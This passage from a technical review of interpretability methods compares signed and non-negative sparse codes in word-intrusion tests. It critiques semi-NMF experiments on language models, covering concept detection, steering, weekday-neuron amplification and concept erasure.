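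Templeton, who later led Anthropic's work on SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, used a signed sparse code with a fixed dictionary of the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, plus 11 directions for grammatical properties such as being a plural noun. Every atom therefore has a label. The code for "carbon" includes 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.3 of "fossil" and 0.13 of "wood". Codes had about 20 non-zero entries on average. People found the intruder 80% of the time, or 84% if they also saw the label.

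### A constraint without a penalty

Luo and colleagues came closest to testing non-negativity alone. They kept skip-gram's vectors from having negative entries, with no sparsity penalty and only 300 dimensions. Their simpler version makes an ordinary training step and then sets any negative entry to zero. If a step would push 5 or more of the 300 entries from positive to negative, the improved version repeatedly multiplies the step size by 0.6 until fewer than 5 would cross zero or the step reaches a minimum size.

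The simpler version scored 61% and the improved version 95%, compared with 33% for ordinary skip-gram. Each question had five top words and an intruder, so guessing would score 17%. The gap between the two non-negative versions is larger than the gap between the simpler one and skip-gram, so details of training can matter as much as the constraint. The non-negative versions also used the same vector for a word and for its role as context, and adapted the step size to each word, so the comparison with skip-gram doesn't isolate the effect of non-negativity. Luo and colleagues don't report how many judges or questions they used.

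The lack of a penalty doesn't mean that the vectors weren't sparse. Skip-gram estimates the probability that two words with vectors $u$ and $w$ really occurred together as

$$\sigma(u\cdot w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u\cdot w}}.$$

With signed vectors, this estimate can be close to zero. For (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the dot product is −2 and the estimate is 0.12. With non-negative vectors, the dot product can't be negative, so the estimate can't fall below 0.5. For two unrelated words, training can at best reduce the dot product to zero, which requires that no dimension be active in both. Skip-gram's objective therefore pushes non-negative vectors toward sparsity. Luo and colleagues don't report how sparse their vectors became, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from zeros.

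### No matched comparison

The table below lists the codes that people judged in these four studies. Where two accuracies appear, the first is for GloVe and the second for word2vec.

| Study | Code | Sign | Sparsity penalty? | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Original vectors | Either | No | 48 to 300 | 57% |
| | Sparse coding | Either | Yes | 500 to 3,000 | 71% |
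| Luo and colleagues | Skip-gram | Either | No | Not reported | 33% |
| | Simpler non-negative version | Non-negative | No | 300 | 61% |
| | Improved non-negative version | Non-negative | No | 300 | 95% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Original vectors | Either | No | 300 | 23%, 26% |
| | Sparse coding | Described as non-negative | Yes | 1,000 | 28%, 42% |
| | SPINE | Non-negative | Yes | 1,000 | 68%, 75% |
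| Templeton | Original vectors (FastText) | Either | No | 300 | 31% |
| | Sparse coding | Unclear | Yes | 3,000 | 77% |
| | Word dictionary | Either | Yes | About 3,000 | 80% |

None of these studies compared signed and non-negative codes at the same sparsity and width. Templeton came closest, using almost the same width for both methods. The signed code scored 80% and sparse coding 77%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Templeton describes the sparse coding method as non-negative, but it also has a signed version, and it isn't clear which one the experiment used. Sparsity probably differed, since the sparse coding vectors had 136 non-zero entries in other experiments in the paper. Atoms that are themselves words may also be easier to recognize, whatever the sign of the code.

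Combining results from different studies doesn't isolate the effect of non-negativity, because score differences between studies could easily hide any such effect. The same sparse coding method scored 28% and 42% in one study and 77% in another. The studies started from different vectors and used different widths, and Templeton drew intruders at random from the bottom half of the ranking without requiring them to rank highly elsewhere.

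Still, the results for signed codes show that a code doesn't have to be non-negative for people to read its dimensions. Sparsity seems to be enough to make dimensions much easier to read than those of dense vectors. The results of Luo and colleagues suggest that non-negativity can also replace an explicit sparsity penalty, at least when the objective pushes unrelated words apart.

It would be fairly easy to run the missing experiment, which would apply signed and non-negative sparse coding to the same word vectors and adjust the penalties until both codes have the same average number of active entries. Ideally, it would test the non-negative code at two widths, because sign splitting can turn a signed code with 1,000 atoms into a non-negative one with 2,000.

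Automatic scores have partly replaced human judges because, as *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) notes, people must evaluate each dimension separately. One such score, DistRatio, compares the average distance between the top words and the intruder word with the average distance among the top words. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) used DistRatio to evaluate another non-negative sparse code and attributed the result to non-negativity and sparsity together.

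*Sparse Word Embeddings Using ℓ1 Regularized Online Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2016) added an L1 penalty to a word2vec method and got more interpretable vectors with fewer than 10% of entries non-zero. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) reported a modest improvement for whole sentences. On image captions, random pairs of sentences had a similarity of −3.12. The top sentences for a dense autoencoder's dimensions scored −3, and adding sparse coding raised this to −2.86. Groups of sentences with related subjects and objects usually scored between −2.8 and −2.2.

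### The negative end of a dimension

The intrusion test shows people only the words with the highest values on a dimension. In a non-negative code, these words cover everything the dimension can mean, because the other words are at or near zero. But in a signed code, the most negative words may have a meaning of their own, which the test misses.

As with PCA in the image study by Zhang and colleagues, this can put signed codes at a disadvantage, because the choice of which end counts as the top is usually arbitrary. Suppose every dimension has one end that people read perfectly and another that looks like noise. Testing one end at random would give 60% accuracy, the average of 100% and the 20% expected from guessing, while testing both ends and keeping the better one would give 100%. Templeton's signed code didn't have this problem, because the vector of the labeling word fixes which end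 is positive, and this may have contributed to its high score.

Ignoring the negative end can also make a signed code look better than it is. Templeton lists complete codes for some randomly selected words. Many of the negative coefficients are on grammatical atoms and are easy to understand, such as −0.38 of "capitalization" for "carbon". Others are puzzling, such as −0.25 of "papal" in the code for "autistic", which also has 0.49 of "preschool" and 0.37 of "epilepsy", or −0.14 of "astronomer" in the code for "Churchill". These coefficients presumably correct errors left by the other atoms, much as a contrast corrects a blend in the example at the start of this reference. Understanding a word's whole code requires making sense of them, but the intrusion test doesn't measure whether people can do so.

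Ranking by absolute value is worse, because it mixes words from a dimension's positive and negative ends in one list. Subramanian and colleagues did this in their printed examples of top words, though not in their intrusion test. In these examples, the top words for one GloVe dimension include "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational". If "kashmir" came from one end and the other three from the opposite end, at least one end would be fairly coherent, even though the combined list looks meaningless.

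### From word vectors to transformers

A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, so "bank" has one vector for both its river and money senses. Transformers compute a new vector for each occurrence. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and colleagues applied non-negative sparse coding to these vectors in BERT, an early transformer from Google, using one dictionary for all its layers. They read the passages where each atom had its highest coefficients, and found atoms for particular senses of a word in the early layers and for broader patterns in later ones. Their method was close to a modern SAE, except that it found the coefficients by a search instead of with an encoder. They used only non-negative codes, so the examples show that such codes can be readable, but not whether signed codes would have been less so.

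COCKATIEL, a method that Fanny Jourdan, Agustin Picard and colleagues published in 2023, uses NMF to find concepts in the activations of text classifiers. The concepts it found in reviews agreed well with the passages that people had marked as relevant.

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, included a signed method. They studied image-captioning models and collected the activations from one late layer whenever the model produced a particular word, such as "dog". They then fitted 20 atoms for each word, using PCA, k-means or semi-NMF with an added L1 penalty. To describe an atom in words, they passed it through the model's output layer and kept the words it made most likely. For "dog", semi-NMF found atoms for black dogs, puppies, long hair and hot dogs.

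For each new image, they took the atom with the largest coefficient and scored how well its words matched the image using CLIPScore, an automatic measure of agreement between pictures and text. They also measured how much the word lists of different atoms overlapped.

| Word | Match: random words | Match: PCA | Match: k-means | Match: semi-NMF | Overlap: PCA | Overlap: k-means | Overlap: semi-NMF |
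|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.559 | 0.599 | 0.610 | 0.004 | 0.501 | 0.086 |
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.509 | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.002 | 0.487 | 0.177 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.554 | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.015 | 0.367 | 0.107 |
| Cat | 0.539 | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.146 |

Semi-NMF matched the images better than PCA for all four words and for "baby", "car", "cake" and "bear". It matched them better than k-means for only three of the eight words, but its atoms overlapped far less. Parekh and colleagues concluded that semi-NMF offers the best balance between matching the images and limiting overlap.

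However, the comparison is unfair to PCA. An atom could be chosen because its coefficient was strongly negative, but its words always came from the positive direction, so they could describe the opposite of what was in the image. This alone might explain why PCA was hardly better than random words for "bus" and "cat".

PCA also measures activations from their average, so its atoms describe how one dog differs from the average dog and need not relate to dogs in general. The k-means atoms are averages of dog activations, so they all contain what the dogs have in common. This probably explains much of their overlap, and it also helps them match any picture of a dog. Reading negative coefficients in the negative direction and adding the average back would make the test more informative. The current test doesn't show how much semi-NMF gains from its non-negative code, especially since the L1 penalty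 is another difference from PCA.

In a small check of how specific the semi-NMF atoms were, Parekh and colleagues labeled 160 test images by hand and looked at those where an atom reached at least half of its highest coefficient. All the images for the "hot dog" atom showed hot dogs, and 93% of those for "black dog" were correct. This fell to 76% for "brown or orange dog" and 50% for "bulldog", because the bulldog atom also responded to toy dogs. Some atoms therefore had more than one meaning even though their coefficients were non-negative.

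Yifei Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, imposed the constraint while training the network itself. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. One version of its objective is

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big],$$

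where $x^+$ is another copy of the image $x$, and $x^-$ is a different image. Like skip-gram, this depends only on dot products, so any rotation of the features is equally good. Wang and colleagues kept the objective and added a function such as ReLU to the output, which makes the features non-negative. The second term is smallest when the features of different images are perpendicular, and for non-negative features this again means that no feature is active in both. They found that the features became sparser and that the images activating a feature more often belonged to the same class.

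This is a cleaner comparison than most tests on word vectors, because the objective stays the same and only the permitted signs change. It shows that non-negativity can turn arbitrary axes into ones that follow recognizable categories. But the non-negative features were also sparser, so the experiment doesn't show whether non-negativity would still help at equal sparsity. It also used image classes instead of human readers.

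Since 2025, much of the work on codes for text has moved to SAEs, with language models describing the features. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to sparse coding and discuss NMF, PCA and ICA as alternatives. In *Beyond Matryoshka*, Tiansheng Wen, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2025) combined a TopK SAE with a non-negative contrastive objective to make text and image embeddings more efficient to search. They cared mainly about accuracy and speed, which don't require anyone to read the dimensions.

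## Causal interventions with semi-NMF features in language models

A reading test can show that a feature has a clear description, but not that the network uses the feature to produce its output. To test that, researchers change the activations inside the network and see how the text changes. Shafran and colleagues did this with features that semi-NMF found in MLP activations, in work posted in June 2025 and published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They chose semi-NMF because Lee and Seung had argued that non-negativity encourages parts-based representations. The causal tests depend very little on the sign of a feature, so their good results support that argument in language models less than they appear to.

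### How the method finds groups of neurons

The method runs sentences through a language model and records the values of all the hidden neurons in one MLP layer at every token. These values form a matrix $A$ with one column per token. Semi-NMF then looks for two matrices with

$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0.$$

In the paper's notation, $Z$ is the dictionary ($D$ in earlier sections) and $Y$ is the code. Each column of $Z$ is a feature, and its entries are the weights of each neuron in that feature, positive or negative. Each row of $Y$ lists how much of one feature every token contains. A reader can find out what a feature responds to by looking at the tokens with the largest values in its row of $Y$.

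The algorithm repeats three steps. First, it holds the code fixed and computes the best dictionary by least squares, with a small constant $\lambda$ to keep the inverse stable:

$$Z\leftarrow AY^\top(YY^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Second, it keeps the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values in each column of $Z$ and sets the rest to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons in each MLP layer, so a feature uses about 143 of them. Third, it holds the dictionary fixed and updates the code:

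$$Y\leftarrow Y\odot\sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}}.$$

Here $[M]_+$ contains the positive entries of $M$ and $[M]_-$ contains the absolute values of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere in both. The product $\odot$, the division and the square root are entrywise.

The numerator minus the denominator equals $Z^\top(A-ZY)$, which measures how well each feature matches the part of the data that the code doesn't reconstruct. A coefficient therefore grows if increasing it would reduce the error and shrinks if decreasing it would. As in Lee and Seung's algorithm, coefficients can't become negative.

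A small example has one neuron, one feature and two tokens, with $Z=1$, $A=(2,-1)$ and $Y=(1,1)$. The positive part of $Z^\top A$ is (2, 0), the negative part is (0, 1), and $Z^\top Z$ is 1. The multipliers are $\sqrt{2/1}$ and $\sqrt{0/2}$, so $Y$ becomes (1.41, 0), and the squared error falls from 5 to 1.34. The next update raises the first coefficient to 1.68, and later updates bring it closer to 2. The second stays at zero, so the code never fits the −1. A signed code of (2, −1) would fit both values exactly.

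The two formulas come from Ding and colleagues, who proved that neither update can increase the error. The dictionary update is the least-squares solution. For the code update, they construct a second function that is never lower than the error and equals it at the current code. The update moves to the lowest point of that function, so the error can't increase. Their proof doesn't cover the 1% rule, which can increase the error by setting entries to zero. Shafran and colleagues adapted that rule from earlier work on sparse NMF.

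A feature $z$ describes a pattern of neurons, but an intervention needs to know what that pattern does to the rest of the model. Through the MLP block's output matrix $W_2$, the feature changes the token's vector by

$$f=W_2z=\sum_j z_jv_j,$$

a weighted sum of the output vectors of its neurons.

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the k-means starting point used by Ding and colleagues matters, comparing it with starts from the singular value decomposition and from random numbers. In layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, the steering scores were 0.47 for k-means, 0.41 for the singular value decomposition and 0.45 for random numbers, and the differences in other layers were similarly small. The k-means start mainly saved time, needing about 1,500 iterations on average, compared with about 3,300 for the random start. The features therefore did not depend on starting near clusters to work, although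 semi-NMF may still find something like clusters from a random start.

### Concept detection

Shafran and colleagues used a small training set. They picked 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of SAE latents, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 features to the activations these sentences produced in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o-mini then described each feature based on the inputs that activated it most. One feature in Llama responded to the word "resonate", another to implementing or establishing something, and a third to historical documents such as stone carvings and old archives.

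The concept detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of how strongly a feature matches new sentences about its description to how strongly it matches neutral ones. More than three quarters of the features had positive scores. Average scores varied a lot by layer. The table gives these averages for 100 features in Llama, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, and shows the effect of keeping more neurons in each feature.

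| Layer | 1% of neurons kept | 5% of neurons kept | 10% of neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 2.60 | 2.51 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

If the logarithm is natural, 2.99 means the match with concept sentences was about 20 times as strong as with neutral ones, and 0.48 means 1.6 times. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer scores so well because its activations have passed through little attention, the mechanism that mixes information between tokens, and so contain fewer entangled concepts.

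They compared semi-NMF with two kinds of SAE. The first kind came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, large public collections of SAEs, and was trained on MLP outputs. Semi-NMF did about as well as these, or somewhat better. The second kind were SAEs with only 100 latents, which they trained themselves on the same sentences and MLP activations as semi-NMF. Semi-NMF did better than these.

The second comparison doesn't test non-negativity, because both SAE designs it used, TopK and L1-penalized, normally have non-negative codes, as semi-NMF does. Semi-NMF and the small SAEs also share the same data and number of atoms, so something else must explain the gap. One candidate is that 200 sentences are too few to train an SAE well. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints to find good ones, but weak sparsity settings gave overly dense latents and strong ones gave many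 dead latents. Semi-NMF has no encoder to train, which is an advantage with so little data, but this advantage doesn't depend on non-negativity.

The comparison with the public SAEs has a different problem. Semi-NMF learned its features from sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate clear concepts, and GPT-4o-mini also wrote the test sentences. The public SAEs learned from far more varied text, and their 100 latents were sampled at random from a much larger dictionary. Some of these latents probably represent things that are harder to illustrate in a sentence.

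### Steering

For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues prompted the model with "I think that" and added a feature to its activations while it continued the text. They set the feature's strength by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the feature, rather than by the length of the added vector, so that they could compare features at equal levels of disturbance. They used seven target values for the divergence and tried each feature in both directions, because some features suppress a concept instead of promoting it. With eight continuations for each of the 14 combinations, they generated 112 texts per feature. GPT-4o-mini graded the texts for the concept and for fluency, and the researchers kept the best result for each feature. On a sample of 50 texts, its grades agreed well with human ones (a rank correlation of 0.8).

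This scoring follows *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for steering and concept detection, which grades concept expression, fluency and instruction following on a scale from 0 to 2. Shafran and colleagues left out instruction following because their models weren't trained for it. They also didn't use a shared list of concepts, since unsupervised methods don't find the same features. Each method therefore steered toward the descriptions of its own features, so methods whose descriptions were easier to satisfy had an advantage.

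Besides the SAEs, they included a supervised baseline called difference-in-means. Given a description, a language model writes 72 sentences that express the concept and 72 that don't. The feature is the average token representation in the first group minus the average in the second:

$$d=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{neutral}}.$$

The subtraction removes what the two groups have in common but leaves in any differences unrelated to the concept. If the concept sentences mention cities more often, for instance, the direction will partly represent cities. Shafran and colleagues think this noise is worst in early layers, where the representations of different words in a sentence have little in common and their average is less informative.

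Semi-NMF steered better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. The table gives its combined concept and fluency scores in Llama for different numbers of neurons per feature.

| Neurons kept per feature | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
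| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Early layers scored low mainly because steering there damaged fluency. A change in layer 0 passes through every later layer. Even the best layer averaged only 0.45 out of 2, a score that perfectly fluent text would get with a concept grade of about 0.25. Features in that layer varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so some steered much better than the average suggests.

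The result is good evidence that semi-NMF finds directions that affect the model's output in the expected way, but weaker evidence about why. As in the detection test, all the SAEs probably had non-negative codes too, and the public ones were also sparse and overcomplete. If those three properties were enough for good steering, the public SAEs should have done at least as well as semi-NMF. Difference-in-means came close to semi-NMF in many layers even though it has no code and gets its direction by subtraction, so a direction doesn't have to come from a non-negative factorization to steer a model well.

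The significance of beating SAEs at steering is also disputed. *AxBench* concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

### Merging features and amplifying weekdays

Semi-NMF can also factorize its own features. If $A\approx Z_0Y_0$, a second factorization $Z_0\approx Z_1Y_1$ with fewer features describes each original feature as a sum of broader ones. Shafran and colleagues did this with 400, 200, 100 and 50 features, then adjusted all the levels together to reduce the total error. This resembles the layered semi-NMF that separated pose, expression and identity in photographs of faces.

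Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF at several levels to GPT-2 Small, using 200 sentences about units of time. At the first level, separate features responded to individual days. At higher levels, one feature responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and another to days of the week in general. This merging is the reverse of feature splitting in SAEs. They argue that feature splitting may reflect how the model combines neurons, and not just how SAEs train.

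In a larger test, Shafran and colleagues measured whether broad features promote the same tokens as the narrow features below them. They used 873 sentences about objects and their parts or members, with 500 narrow features and 200 broad ones. For each broad feature, they took the ten tokens that each of its narrow features promoted most, and counted how many were among the broad feature's top 50. The share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen narrow features.

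They take this as evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and not to the factorization. But the second factorization is fitted so that its broad features can reconstruct the narrow ones, which guarantees some overlap. Even an average of unrelated features would probably promote some of the tokens that each of them promotes. A better control would group narrow features at random, average each group, and compare the average with the features in it.

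In the weekday experiment, Shafran and colleagues listed the neurons with the largest weights in each day's feature. The seven lists overlapped heavily with one another but hardly at all with those of random other features. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the working days. In GPT-2 Large, they then separately amplified the core neurons that all seven days share and the neurons exclusive to one day. The table shows how much this changed the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities. Each column stands for one set of amplified neurons, and each row for the day whose logit changed.

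| Logit of | Mon only | Tue only | Wed only | Thu only | Fri only | Sat only | Sun only | Shared core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | **2.0** | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 5.8 |
| Tuesday | −0.8 | **0.5** | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 |
| Wednesday | −1.0 | −2.2 | **2.5** | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 5.4 |
| Thursday | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | **4.5** | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | 5.8 |
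| Friday | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | **1.3** | −0.5 | −0.8 | 6.0 |
| Saturday | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | **2.4** | −0.8 | 5.4 |
| Sunday | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | **2.6** | 4.7 |

The core neurons promoted every day about equally. Each set of exclusive neurons promoted its own day and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. The core neurons thus seem to make the model more likely to name a weekday, while the exclusive neurons influence which one it names.

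This mechanism is clear, but it isn't purely additive. The Tuesday neurons raised the logit of "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and lowered the logits of the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. Relative to "Monday", the logit of "Tuesday" rose by 3.8, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 45, and most of that change came from lowering "Monday". A nose in Lee and Seung's face dictionary can only add to the picture, but a semi-NMF feature can also suppress tokens, because its neurons can have negative weights and their output vectors can point away from a token. The features can therefore be contrasts even though the code is non-negative.

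### Sparse features and a small dictionary

The 1% rule limits how many neurons make up each feature, but semi-NMF doesn't directly limit how many of the 100 features can be active on a token, as SAEs do for their latents. The code may still contain many zeros because non-negativity tends to produce them, but Shafran and colleagues don't report its L0, so their study doesn't show whether readable features require sparse codes.

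The steering table provides some evidence about sparse features, because it compares different numbers of neurons per feature while the code stays non-negative. Raising the share of neurons per feature from 1% to 10% lowered the steering score in every layer, by 22% on average. Shafran and colleagues describe 1% as the best setting for both tests, but their detection scores don't clearly favor it. At 10%, detection was slightly better in four of the six layers and worse in the other two. Fewer neurons per feature therefore seem to help with steering but make little difference to how well a description predicts where a feature appears.

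Hoyer's face experiments suggest that this difference matters, since sparse atoms produced parts of faces and sparse coefficients produced whole faces. Applying conclusions about semi-NMF to SAEs is therefore risky, even though both have non-negative codes and dictionaries whose entries can be positive or negative.

The dictionary is also far from overcomplete, with only 100 features for 14,336 neurons. Readable features evidently don't require an overcomplete dictionary when the text covers only a few dozen concepts. This is weak evidence about ordinary text, which contains far more concepts than 100 features could separate.

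Shafran and colleagues varied the number of features from 100 to 400. More features usually gave better detection scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma they gave worse ones, perhaps because that layer had fewer than 400 meaningful concepts to find in these sentences. The sign constraint was the same throughout, so these differences must come from width. But going from 100 to 400 features covers only a small part of the gap between semi-NMF and SAEs with tens of thousands of latents. Shafran and colleagues left larger dictionaries to future work because these would require more engineering.

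### Tests that give the same result for a feature and its negative

A non-negative code gives each feature a definite direction because it removes the arbitrary choice between $z$ and $-z$ that exists in a signed code. If non-negativity makes features meaningful, the positive direction should be the meaningful one.

The steering test can't show this, because it keeps only the better result from each feature's two directions. In later layers, the descriptions don't depend on the direction either. Shafran and colleagues multiplied each feature's output vector by the matrix that produces the logits, then described the feature from the tokens with the highest and lowest values. Reversing the feature only swaps these two sets of tokens, so a feature and its negative would get essentially the same score.

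Keeping only the better result leaves out how often the positive direction did better, which would be the most useful information here. For a method with arbitrary signs, such as PCA, one would expect it to do better about half the time. If it did better 90% of the time for semi-NMF, that would be good evidence that the constraint produces meaningful directions. Shafran and colleagues could calculate this rate from the texts they already have.

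The detection test depends on direction because it describes a feature from the tokens with the highest coefficients and measures how closely new activations align with the positive direction. Any special benefit of non-negativity is therefore more likely to appear in detection. But semi-NMF's clearest advantage over the public SAEs was in steering, where direction hardly matters.

### The missing signed comparison

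None of the experiments allows negative numbers in $Y$. The change would be easy to make, because the multiplicative update could simply give way to least squares:

$$Y\leftarrow(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top A.$$

Without the 1% rule, this version would be uninformative, because any invertible mixture of the features would fit equally well and the algorithm would not favor readable ones. The rule excludes most mixtures. Suppose one feature is (1, 1, 0, 0), another is (0, 0, 1, 1), and each feature may use only two neurons. Their sum and difference use all four neurons, so the rule excludes them, and the two original features remain the natural choice even if coefficients can be negative.

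The 1% rule could therefore explain much of what the paper credits to non-negativity. The proofs about semi-NMF show that a non-negative code on its own requires at most one extra atom, which is a very weak restriction for a dictionary of 100. But relaxing the rule to 10% lowered steering scores only moderately and barely affected detection, so a strict limit on neurons isn't the whole explanation. Testing both versions of $Y$, each with and without the rule, would settle much of this question.

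PCA and ICA, which are established signed methods, could have provided a rougher comparison, but Shafran and colleagues left them out because earlier studies had found them worse than SAEs in causal tests. Barez and colleagues confirm that PCA did worse than most baselines on *AxBench*, including SAEs, in both steering and detection. But they also describe a 2026 study by Liu and Han, who found that ICA performed about as well as SAEs and attributed its earlier poor results to implementations that didn't suit neural network activations.

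PCA looks better in another kind of causal test. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from MIB, a benchmark that tests whether researchers can isolate one variable in a model and control the model's answers by changing it. The variables were the continent, country and language associated with an entity, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

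| Model | Method | Continent | Language | Country | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | PCA | 70.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 77.9 |
| | SAE | 71.7 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PCA | 74.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 74.3 |
| | SAE | 70.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 65.6 |

PCA and SAEs each won four of the eight comparisons, but PCA's two largest leads were 13 and 9 points, while SAEs always led by less than 4. The test uses labeled examples to choose which atoms to change, so it measures whether a few atoms contain the variable, not whether a person could interpret them. Still, it shows that a signed code with perpendicular atoms can clearly isolate variables the model uses, so the reason for leaving out PCA is weaker than it looked in 2025.

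### Signed coefficients at a larger scale

Semi-NMF itself hasn't had a large-scale test. Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, describe it as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and say systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. The closest follow-ups also come from Shafran and Geva's group, so they aren't independent replications.

*From Directions to Regions* moves to a different method, a mixture of factor analyzers, which divides the space of activations into regions. Within region $k$, it describes an activation as

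$$x\approx\mu_k+W_kc,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the center of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions of variation around it, and the coordinates $c$ can be positive or negative. The weights that assign an activation to regions are non-negative and add up to 1, much like a soft version of k-means. One region in Llama covered genres of fiction. Its center promoted words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", while one of its directions promoted "fantasy", "tale" and "RPG".

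Shafran, Ronen and colleagues trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each. With 8,000 regions, the centers and directions add up to 88,000 atoms, compared with 4,096 dimensions in Llama, so the dictionary is heavily overcomplete. Each activation uses mainly the atoms of one or a few regions. The dictionary is therefore overcomplete and its code sparse, as in SAEs, but only part of the code is non-negative.

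They interpreted the two ends of each direction separately, using the 12 contexts with the highest coordinates and the 12 with the lowest, and found both ends readable. Labelers could answer that a set of contexts had no pattern, but the graduate students and the language model rarely did. This is evidence that negative coefficients can be as readable as positive ones if each end gets its own description.

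But labelers may find some pattern too easily, because all the contexts come from the same region and are already similar. The ten directions within a region are also partly arbitrary, since rotating them all together fits the data equally well. If labelers find a pattern at both ends of these directions, they might also find one along many others.

In the steering test, moving an activation toward a region's center usually worked better than adding an SAE feature or a difference-in-means direction. It roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, apart from one layer. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve the results, which is some evidence that good steering doesn't require a very wide dictionary. The test didn't include the signed directions, and moving toward a point is a different intervention from adding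 a vector, so the gain can't be attributed to either sign.

### Erasing concepts

Features can also be used to remove knowledge from a model. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tried to erase 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they fitted semi-NMF to MLP activations on 300 sentences about it and 300 neutral ones. They selected features that were at least twice as strong on tokens from the concept sentences as on tokens from the neutral ones, and had a language model check that these features matched the concept. Finally, they removed the selected features' directions from the MLP weights.

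They also applied a related method, EMBER, to the token embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token. EMBER, whose code is signed, uses the least-squares update above and then keeps only the 1% of tokens with the largest absolute coefficients for each feature. The sparsity here is therefore in the code, and the features can use any number of dimensions. To erase a concept, EMBER subtracts the matching features from the embeddings of the tokens that contain them.

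The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. A good method lowers accuracy on the erased concept without lowering it on similar topics. CRISP trains the model to suppress SAE latents that respond to the concept. The noise baseline changes the same embeddings as EMBER, but in random directions and by amounts scaled to EMBER's edits.

| Method | Gemma: erased concept | Gemma: similar topics | Llama: erased concept | Llama: similar topics |
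|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 73.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 |
| Semi-NMF | 43.7 | 69.9 | 43.8 | 75.1 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 36.9 | 76.6 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 86.4 | 45.8 | 85.4 |
| Noise | 62.2 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 90.6 |

Semi-NMF removed much of the knowledge, so its features affect what the model can answer. But CRISP removed more in both models and did slightly less damage to similar topics. Semi-NMF outperformed SAEs in steering but not in erasure, though CRISP also retrains the model, while the semi-NMF method edits the weights directly. Like steering in both directions, erasing a feature from the weights doesn't depend on its sign, because removing a direction from a weight matrix also removes its opposite.

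Combining semi-NMF with EMBER reduced accuracy on the erased concepts more than either method alone, to 37.7% in Gemma and 29.1% in Llama. Models edited with the combination also relearned less when Suslik and colleagues trained them on a few paragraphs about the concept. Accuracy in Llama rose to 35%, compared with 76% after CRISP.

EMBER's results show that sparse features can be specific and causally important without a non-negative code. Its features came from a signed code, and subtracting them worked far better than random changes to the same embeddings, especially in Llama, and did relatively little harm to similar topics. After an erasure that included EMBER, Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry but no longer recognized Harry Potter. Suslik and colleagues didn't try a non-negative code on the same embeddings, so it isn't clear whether one would have worked better.

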